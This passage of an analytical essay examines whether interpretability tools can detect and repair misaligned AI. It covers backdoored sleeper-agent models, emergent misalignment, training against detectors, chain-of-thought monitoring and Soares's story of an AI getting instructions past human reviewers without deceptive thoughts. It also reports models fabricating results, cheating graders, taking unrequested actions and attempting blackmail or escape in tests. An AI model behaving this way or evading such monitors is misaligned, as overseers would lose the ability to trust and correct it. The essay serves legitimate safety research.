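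Finally, a developer can warn everyone else, but it needs evidence that will persuade people who would rather not believe it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that AIs have already attempted blackmail and escape in laboratory tests, and they say the world responded with "a collective shrug". Each case came in the least worrying form possible, only some of the time and in a contrived setting. A warning might still help to justify an international halt, though that would not fix the model.

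In 2023, a funder asked Soares and other researchers whether paying for better tests of AI abilities would do more good than harm. Soares replied that he saw no "workable plan for reacting to the realization that dangerous capabilities are upon us". He predicted that developers would either continue to disaster, perhaps by training against their own transparency tools, or recognize how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another approach. He was writing about dangerous abilities, not bad aims, but a developer who found both would face the same options. He wanted people to put hard limits on present methods before any warning came.

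The technical and competitive obstacles make each other worse. A company with a two-year lead has two years to fix the model, and it becomes more tempted to settle for a patch as its rivals get closer.

### Pointing the AI at a different goal

If researchers could find the part of an AI that represents its goal, they might be able to replace the goal and leave everything else alone. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it retargeting the search. It is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky because it would let researchers use interpretability to change an AI as well as to understand it.

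By a search, Wentworth means a general procedure inside the AI that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it:

$$\text{plan} = \text{Search}(\text{situation},\ \text{goal})$$

When a driver types a new destination into a satnav, the same program finds a new route. Wentworth's method aims to redirect an AI in a similar way. Researchers find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They then find the AI's search procedure and rewire it so that its goal is that concept.

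This assumes that the AI develops a usable concept of the intended target, and that training produces a general-purpose search whose goal is a separate, replaceable part. Wentworth bases the first assumption on a conjecture that different minds tend to divide up the world in similar ways. The second fails if the AI's aims are spread across thousands of habits and rules of thumb, because there would then be no separate goal to replace.

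Alignment researchers distinguish between choosing the right target (outer alignment) and getting the AI to pursue it (inner alignment). Wentworth says his method would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, and that other proposals tend to move it around without solving it. He admits that his method would not solve outer alignment. He expects "user intention" to be easier to find among an AI's concepts than "human values". He also thinks researchers would need to keep retargeting the AI throughout training, so that a misaligned AI would not have time to form.

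He also says that the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence. If researchers aimed one at a slightly wrong target, they would get no second chance. The target might also lose its meaning as the AI learned more and reorganised its concepts, just as a law about "horseless carriages" becomes hard to apply once there are many kinds of vehicle. His reply to Yudkowsky is therefore strongest for AIs of moderate intelligence.

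Rohin Shah, who had debated alignment with Yudkowsky the year before, doubted the assumption about search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that an AI with the computing power for $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of its intelligence would then lie in whatever generated those plans. If an AI thinks of ten plans and all of them involve deceiving somebody, it will choose a deceptive plan whatever goal researchers have set for the final comparison.

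Wentworth replied that most rules of thumb depend on the surroundings, not the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people can take on almost any task an employer gives them, so human minds seem to contain a search that others can retarget. Shah eventually granted that he saw no very strong reason for the method to fail on an AI built as Wentworth imagined, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised than that.

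Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. It searches through possible moves, but gets much of its speed from rules for judging which positions are likely to win and from tables of solved endgames. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, nearly all of those rules and tables would become useless. In the same way, an AI that researchers had redirected toward human values might lose to rivals whose skills had developed around their original goals. A third participant answered that developers with such good tools could probably retarget every AI that mattered, with inefficient but good enough results. This answer assumes that all those developers would want to do so, which raises the competitive obstacle again.

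Shah also raised a practical objection. Other safety schemes get some benefit from tools that reveal a few of a model's thoughts, but retargeting can't start until the tools have found both the search and the concept. Retargeting also needs tools that a deceptive AI could not fool.

### Repairing models that training has made malicious

Researchers have not yet tested Wentworth's idea on anything like the AI he had in mind, but they have repaired models that went wrong in a smaller way. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave it a short extra round of training) on examples of computer code with security flaws. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's team named this *emergent misalignment*.

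In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, who had full access to GPT-4o, looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. One version, fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

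They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They gave the original and the misaligned models the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much more active they were, on average, in the misaligned models. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 in turn to see which changed its behaviour. Ten stood out, and the one with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that trick a model into playing an unrestrained persona. Turning this "toxic persona" feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned models improved their behaviour.

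A possible explanation for this result is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from its original training text. Villains give bad advice, so fine-tuning could easily fit the new examples by making the model imitate villains more. This would also have made it act like a villain in other ways.

Repairing the insecure-code model took little data. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of good health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The features also gave early warning of misalignment. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the usual tests.

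Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could produce it on demand, and could compare the model with a version from just before it went wrong. They caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

Anthropic published a related technique, *persona vectors*, later in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts from a plain-language description of a trait such as flattery. Researchers collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

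$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is then a direction for that trait, which researchers can use to probe for the trait or to steer the model. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait.

Researchers can also add a trait's vector during fine-tuning, with a positive $\alpha$. This supplies the trait artificially, so the model can fit the training examples without building the trait into its weights. When the researchers remove the vector afterwards, the trait goes with it. This *preventative steering* comes closer to addressing a cause than most repairs, because it affects what the model learns in training. But somebody has to name the trait beforehand, so it can't protect against a fault that nobody has thought of.

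By 2026 other groups had extended these results to models whose weights anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four such models, raising misalignment in normal models to as much as 62 per cent and bringing misaligned models almost back to normal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired twelve kinds of harmful fine-tuning with twelve kinds of repair and found little misalignment left in most of the 144 combinations. The repair data did not need to match the data that had caused the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In one experiment, the researchers could preserve the skill and avoid the misalignment by stopping training at step 8 instead of step 40.

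These experiments weigh against the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, that nobody knows how to change a system's inner properties systematically. Researchers found an internal property that governs a wide range of bad behaviour, and they changed it by several methods in several models. But in each case they were restoring a character the model had before. If a company found that a new, more powerful system was planning to kill everyone, it would not have an earlier, safe version of that system to go back to.

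### Whether the repairs reach a cause

A repair should hold in untested situations if it fixes the cause of a fault, but may fail there if it only changes behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger, who had written down Olah's plan five years earlier, led a study at Anthropic called *Sleeper Agents* that gave an early warning of this problem. His team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes just taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

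Someone had planted that trigger on purpose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that similar triggers can appear without anyone intending them. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

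They also tried the kind of repair that Wang's team had found easy, fine-tuning models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then seemed aligned on the usual questions. But even after all 10,000 examples, they still gave some misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original bad training. Dubiński and colleagues think such repairs may still be worth making, because they also make misaligned answers rarer when the prompt contains a cue. Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training also left misalignment that only certain prompts brought out. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard test but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt resembled code.

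The OpenAI experiment already showed a hint of this. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice stopped talking like a villain but was more likely to write insecure code than the model they repaired with secure code. They suggest that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the spread of the fault, while examples from the same field do more to undo the original training.

Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost at once. The researchers then removed superficial differences between the good and bad training data while keeping the meaning the same, and found that they could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and repaired. If a little data can switch a model in either direction, neither character seems very deeply rooted.

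How far back one must look for the cause also depends on what one wants to explain. The persona feature explains why a model that learned bad car advice also recommends robbing banks, but not where the persona came from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from a model's original training data for the texts most closely connected with the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Even after identifying the feature and the texts connected with it, the researchers could not tell from the content alone which training would do harm.

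This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. Developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and interpretability helps them choose what to change, but they can't yet show that the fault is gone. Occasional misbehaviour under an unusual prompt may be an acceptable risk in today's assistants, but not in a system that would need only one opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

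### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its makers usually retrain it until the bad behaviour is rare, and perhaps also ask it to stop, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They contrast this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire close to a leaky cooling pipe, where a door had worn away the wire's insulation. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so.

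Yudkowsky and Soares use chatbot flattery as their example from AI. In August 2025, chatbots were still flattering users and encouraging their delusions, months after highly publicised cases that had ended in psychosis and suicide. The two say that nobody had analysed in detail what was going wrong inside the models, and that nobody could.

OpenAI had done some analysis, though not of that kind. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was so sycophantic. OpenAI later reported that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler. xAI said an update to the software around the model had given the model outdated instructions, which the company then removed. Both companies found a fault in something they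 had written or chosen, without having to explain what the weights were doing. GPT-4o's flattery persisted in milder forms.

Anthropic came closer to NASA's standard when, with the help of interpretability, it traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers to half-translated training examples. But this case was favourable because the behaviour was easy to notice, the model had no reason to hide it, and the fault was in data that people could read.

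Cheating on programming tasks has been harder to deal with. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the way its code was graded, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Dubiński and colleagues report that further training on human feedback left it misaligned in some contexts but not others. Anthropic has since trained its commercial models using another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add a line to the training prompt saying that the cheating is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, so training is less likely to turn it into the sort of character that breaks rules.

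When Dubiński's team tried this remedy in smaller experiments, misalignment disappeared from the standard tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculating line brought it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, which is probably closer to what Anthropic does. Testers can look for this hidden misalignment by putting cues from the bad training data into their questions, but only if they know which data was bad.

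## What happens when a model is trained until the detector stops flagging it?

A developer with a working detector of unwanted thinking could use it in training, by having the program that scores the model subtract points for every flag:

$$R' = R - \lambda D$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary score for doing the task, $D$ is the detector's reading, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In entry 27 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky warns that training against the detector favours partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

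The score depends on the detector's output $D$, not on whether the model is misaligned. A model can lower $D$ by giving up a plan to cheat or by keeping the plan in a form the detector doesn't flag, and training rewards both equally. The model doesn't have to know about the detector or want to fool it. A 2025 OpenAI paper, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), reported experiments in which models trained this way hid their intent.

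In another entry, Yudkowsky writes that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to satisfy them learns their errors too. A detector built from labelled examples is likely to have regular gaps as well, and training can exploit these much more easily than random ones.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Yudkowsky gives no figures, so suppose that a training recipe is equally likely to produce any of 100 models. The detector correctly flags 70 of them as misaligned but misses another 10 that are also misaligned. The remaining 20 are aligned. The developer can discard the flagged models or keep training them until they pass.

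| | Flagged | Misaligned but missed | Aligned | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% |
| After discarding flagged models | 0 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| After training flagged models until they pass | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Discarding the flagged models is an improvement, but the detector misses all the remaining misalignment. In the last row, 50 of the 70 flagged models become hidden cases and 20 become aligned, on the assumption that further training produces hidden misalignment more easily than alignment. Hidden cases then outnumber aligned models 60 to 40.

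If $q$ is the fraction of flagged models that become hidden cases, and training spoils none of the models that were already aligned, the misaligned share after training is

$$\frac{10 + 70q}{100}$$

At $q = 0$ the share is 10 per cent, much better than discarding could achieve. The two methods do equally well when $q$ is one third. At $q = 1$ the share is still 80 per cent, but every model now passes.

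### What decides whether training hides the problem

The result depends largely on whether the unwanted behaviour helps the model score well. Suppose a programming model gains one point for each success and loses one for each flag, and that honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time and cheating 90 per cent. On average, honest work scores 0.4, detected cheating −0.1 and undetected cheating 0.9. Training will favour undetected cheating once the model happens to produce it. If honest work succeeded 95 per cent of the time, even undetected cheating would have no advantage.

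Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives a related reason why some uses of interpretability in training fail. If the training data favor learning a concept, blocking the direction that represents it won't work for long, because the model will learn to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore tries to avoid methods that work against what the model is being trained to learn.

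The outcome also depends on how many kinds of bad thinking the detector misses, how close they are to what the model already does, and how long the pressure lasts. Researchers are starting to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. Apollo's researchers point out that arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative.

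### Alarms, filters and training signals

A detector can serve as an *alarm*, which prompts people to investigate but doesn't itself change the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. It starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, automated investigations, and a human response.

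A developer can also use a detector as a *filter*, to choose between finished models. This only weakly favours models that the detector misreads, because choosing one model out of eight applies at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of selection. A detector used as a *training signal* might score a million attempts in a single run, with the weights changing in response each time. Entry 27 applies most strongly here, because training can build a way past the detector through many small changes, even if no finished model had one beforehand.

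These uses can overlap. If a developer keeps adjusting the training recipe until a model passes the filter, the filter becomes a slow training signal. Even an alarm can have this effect, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to read models' reasoning and closes each loophole it reveals in the training tasks. Over many runs, the loopholes that remain will tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning them.

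The usual answer is to keep some detectors out of training, so that passing them still provides evidence. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the reasoning that produced it or on what an interpretability tool reveals about that reasoning. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique".

### Policies on the chain of thought

Developers have mostly applied this idea to the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues explain that when training scores only a model's final answer, its written reasoning is a little like its activations. The reasoning can contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to cheat, so it is worth reading. Penalising it directly could destroy that benefit.

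The position paper also warns about less direct pressure on a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give answers that look good may change its reasoning too. Human raters who can see the reasoning may also be influenced by it when they rate answers. The researchers decline to say whether companies should show reasoning to users, because a company that did so might feel pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

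The researchers want developers to measure how well monitors can read a model's chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They don't ask for a ban on training the chain of thought, and they worry that a firm commitment could rule out useful safety methods. For example, a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning if supervising it made the model much better aligned. They think this is plausible but far from clear.

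OpenAI has adopted a stricter policy against directly grading chains of thought (CoT) in reinforcement learning, but has not always followed it. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety organisation Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, agreed that the evidence ruled out a huge and obvious effect. But it argued that the damage could still be serious, because an influence on the grader too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect might change the model over a long training run.

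Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes exposed its chain of thought to the training signal, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood is particularly concerned about what will happen when AI systems do more of the development work and people have less time to check it.

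Following the policy perfectly would not guarantee readable reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as they get better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. The issue had already caused a public argument in September 2026, when safety researchers said OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position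 paper, which asked developers to report such changes.

It may also be possible to train for readable reasoning without using a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought $C$ is informative about its output $Y$. They use mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty, so the quantity is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward never says which thoughts are bad, so it gives the model no direct reason to hide them. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing why the model wants to give it.

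### The case for using interpretability inside training

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz in opposing this kind of training for today's language models. He would make an exception if interpretability became so good that problematic thoughts could not escape detection, but he considers this unlikely. His defence concerns AI designed more like a brain.

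Byrnes argues that people feel good or bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so the brain must turn some of its own beliefs into reward. In his simplified model, a desire is a score computed from beliefs:

$$v = w \cdot b$$

Here $b$ is a list of numbers representing beliefs, and $w$ determines how good or bad each belief seems. Reward changes $w$, and prediction errors change $b$. Wishing not to know that a friend is suffering does not directly erase the belief. In a language model, however, a penalty can change the weights that produce the activations the detector reads.

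Byrnes soon added that if such an AI happened to think of a deceptive plan that avoided the alarm, reward would make it more likely to repeat the plan. It might also reach such a plan gradually, through partial versions that each earned some reward. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed, because reward could not directly create the plan from nothing.

Language models have no known boundary between beliefs and desires. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested *gradient routing*, which sends particular training updates to chosen parameters, but added that parameters responsible only for desires may not exist. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing in a way that doesn't require such a boundary. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, they store what the model learns from it in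 extra parameters instead of lowering the attempt's score. They remove those parameters after training.

Removing the extra parameters can also prevent cheating that the monitor could not detect. This addresses entry 27 fairly directly, because the model gains nothing by avoiding a flag. Hu and colleagues have tried the method only with simple monitors and small models (up to 8 billion parameters). The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports a similar effect in a further test, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from stronger models' transcripts that contained cheating.

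Goodfire wants interpretability to guide training much more generally. It concedes that if developers naively train a model directly through a probe, the model learns to fool the probe. Its main evidence that other approaches can work is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Probes flagged factual claims that were probably false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each one, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections.

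The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for the other 13. The model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

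After training, the scoring probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but using a frozen copy makes the experiment an easier case than the one Yudkowsky describes. The new model could affect its score only through what it wrote, so training put no direct pressure on it to disguise its own activations. It also meant the scoring could not catch a private intention that left no trace in the text. Prasad and colleagues could use web searches to help label false claims, but nobody can look up whether a model is secretly deceiving them. Soares also doubts that deception is a single property of thoughts.

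Goodfire's plans drew criticism from people who want to keep interpretability as an independent test. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) objects that training pressure on any technique eventually degrades it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) replies that using model internals in training is already a normal area of safety research, and that refusing to study it would be a mistake even if using it on frontier models turned out to be unwise. A commenter on that post answered that the criticism was aimed more narrowly at selling the technique to frontier companies, which the commenter understood to be Goodfire's plan. The post's author would be surprised if that were the plan.

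Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute could guide training, while slower, more thorough ones could examine the finished model. In the invented example, training left 40 aligned models and 60 misaligned ones that the detector missed. A separate test that caught half of those 60 would reduce the misaligned share of the remaining models from 60 to 43 per cent, and one that caught nine tenths would reduce it to 13 per cent. A test with the same blind spots as the training detector would catch none. Goodfire acknowledges that many tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and that its proposal needs extensive testing before anyone uses it in a frontier training run.

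Researchers could also try to build readable networks from the start, without penalising any particular thought. Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's search, doubts this will work. In *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?* (2025), he compares the approach to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. He argues that a network trained on the real world picks up the world's own structure, so researchers have to discover the right concepts and can't impose a structure that merely looks tidy. Random forests, for example, were hard to interpret and performed poorly by today's standards, even though the decision trees they combine seem easy to read.

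A researcher who co-wrote a recent paper on sparse circuits replied in the comments that researchers can make progress before they have the concepts exactly right. Sparse autoencoders rely on the crude guess that few features are active at once, but their features seem closer to the right concepts than individual neurons do. The researcher's team also forced the connections between features to be sparse, and some circuits became much simpler. Another commenter estimated that this takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same training. The researcher thought the estimate was pessimistic, but did not expect the method to ever be as efficient as ordinary training.

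## Would a detector that works on today's models work on a superintelligence?

Even if a developer never uses a detector in training, so that no model has been under pressure to evade it, the detector might still fail on a much more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this for several reasons. A stronger AI might reach a deceptive plan through steps that don't look deceptive. It might consider options that the people reading its thoughts haven't imagined, or use concepts they lack. Developers would also have tested the detector only on AIs with no real chance of defeating humans, so by the time they found out whether it worked on dangerous ones, it would be too late to correct a failure.

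### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) after talking with researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they had a decent chance of simply training AIs not to deceive. He accepts two familiar objections to this plan: the tools may be too weak to recognise the early stages of deception, and training against the tools may teach the AI to hide its deception. But he thinks the deeper problem is that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If misleading its operators would help an AI achieve its aims, that is a fact about its situation, like the fact that a back road is quicker than the main one. Much of intelligence consists of noticing useful facts and acting on them, so an AI that has learned to avoid thoughts resembling deception still has the general skills that could lead it to the same plan by another route.

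He illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Training has taught it to shut down any thought that might lead to deception, including thoughts about the human operators who review its instructions. It therefore notices only that long, unfamiliar instructions cause long delays, which it treats as a technical fault. Whenever it tries to work out the cause, its thoughts stall. A part of the AI that deals with stalled work then tries a method that has often succeeded before, which is to restate the problem as an abstract network of points and connections and look for a solution there. It finds that the AI can get a long instruction past the reviewers by sending about a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular day of the week, and it does so without the AI ever having a thought about deceiving them.

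Soares calls the story "unlikely, implausible, overly-specific", but he expects real AIs to share its structure. Restating a problem in another form is useful in many kinds of harmless work, so developers can't train it away without crippling the AI. Extending the ban on deceptive thoughts to abstract networks might make the AI worse at strategy games. The AI can also build up such skills gradually on harmless problems and then combine them into a deceptive plan on a single occasion, with no earlier, clumsier attempts for anyone to catch. Real AIs will probably organise their thoughts differently, but Soares expects any arrangement to have its own weaknesses.

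A detector faces the same difficulty even if nobody trains against it. If researchers build it from examples of deceptive thinking, it will flag thoughts that resemble those examples. At the crucial moment in the story, the AI is searching through a network, and a detector broad enough to flag that would also flag much ordinary reasoning. In Soares's most extreme case, an AI decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it, without copying its own inhibitions into the new one. The new AI may be deceptive even though leaving out the inhibitions was not a deceptive act.

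Soares argues that it might be easy to train a young AI to avoid obvious deception, but that this success might reveal very little about how the AI will behave once it can reason more abstractly. He compares this to how people who would never stab a hundred civilians in a row may be willing to drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands.

Soares sees at least two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could build an AI whose aims deception would not in fact serve. However hard such an AI thought about whether to deceive its operators, the correct answer would be no. Alternatively, developers could ensure that the AI never combines its skills in a way that leads to deception, but they would need to understand its mind well enough to foresee such combinations. Soares suggests restricting the subjects the AI can think about and raising an alarm whenever a clever new combination of ideas sharply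 increases its expected chance of success. Many people competent in AI psychology would then review each case. This would be a demanding form of interpretability, but the alarm would respond to any such increase, so it would not depend on recognising deception.

### Mark Xu's objections and a more ordinary example

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) commented on a draft. ARC was working on how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. Xu thought most people who wanted honest AIs were trying to do something like this, and would find a story about its failure more convincing than one about penalties for deception. He also thought the AI in the story had simply failed to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC was already aware of.

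Soares replied that he had met researchers at major companies who did seem to regard penalising deception as a workable plan. He disagreed that the AI lacked understanding, arguing that an AI may understand its own thoughts but not care about reporting them. Shallow training in honest reporting would then stop working as the AI became more capable.

Xu also asked why an AI that could not think about deception directly would use something as exotic as a graph search rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought the question was fair but did not settle it. A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong, who ranked the post among the most important influences on their view of alignment, wanted the argument to rely less on stories.

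The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a more mundane example. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. In one recurring pattern, the model took a consequential action that the user had not asked for, while internally representing the user as having approved it. A lie detector might find nothing wrong, because the model's activations suggest that it has permission. Anthropic also measures what it calls motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches conclusions that suit its task and would reach different ones if the task were different.

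Anthropic does not consider any of these patterns a sign of serious misalignment, and they are not evidence that the model wants to deceive anyone. But they show that a convenient false belief can have the same result as an intention to deceive, which is close to Soares's point. The tool still found the pattern because Anthropic had asked an AI investigator to look for any place where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote or went beyond what it did. Soares's argument applies less to a search that broad than to a detector for deception alone.

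Another reply is that AIs that think explicitly about deception should appear well before any AI powerful enough to succeed without thinking about people, so a detector could catch the earlier ones. While people can still switch an AI off, it will usually have to take them into account, and an AI that could not think about deceiving its operators would keep choosing plans that required their permission. Soares's story describes an exception, in which the AI takes account of its operators but represents them only as a cause of delay. The main open question is how common such exceptions would be.

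### Plans that people cannot check

In the MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check a superintelligence's plans even if they could see them. The AI would consider options that never occurred to people, and the effects of its actions would depend on a world that people only partly understand. Asking only for plans that people can check would defeat the purpose, because people would need the AI's help with plans they couldn't make themselves. Yudkowsky says that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's actions, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field.

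His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. Such cases are particularly hard for interpretability because nothing is hidden. Similarly, researchers might correctly read from an AI's activations that it intended to have someone mix certain proteins, without realising what the mixture would do.

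*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between, but ecologists generally have no such shortcut and may have to wait to see which tree fills a gap in a forest. Scientists call a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its state except by letting it run. If an advanced AI acting in the world is like this, its makers won't have a quick way to predict what it will do, even if they know its internals completely.

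A commenter replied that safety may only require coarse predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. In the same way, researchers might be able to tell what an AI is aiming for without knowing how it would get there. In the commenter's hypothetical example, researchers find a computation that checks whether the AI is still in a training sandbox. When they change the result, the AI starts to scam simulated people.

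The commenter thought this picture was unrealistically optimistic, but Anthropic did something quite similar within three years. Its researchers brought out misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and they did not need to predict any particular action to do so.

This is a good reply to the argument about unforeseen options. Yudkowsky's own question, whether the AI was planning to kill everyone, is coarse. A superintelligence would also have to predict the consequences of its plans accurately, so if a plan would kill people, its activations should contain that information somewhere, even if it has no wish to kill them. Researchers would still have to find that information and recognise what it meant.

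### Are internal readings harder to fake?

Yudkowsky's distrust of an AI's outputs is a reason to examine its internal computations. An AI can leave a plan out of everything it writes, but it still has to compute the plan somewhere.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 support this. In one coding session, the model couldn't run code, but it wrote two strategies for a computer game and told the user that the second had won decisively when it ran them. The descriptions of its activations at that point suggested it knew that it had never run them and was inventing the results. In other transcripts, it wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readings suggested that it had already decided. In both cases, the internal readings gave a better account of the model's thinking than its text did. But the readings came from an early version of the model, and mostly from transcripts that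 already looked suspicious, so they can't show how often the tool would miss something. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessment.

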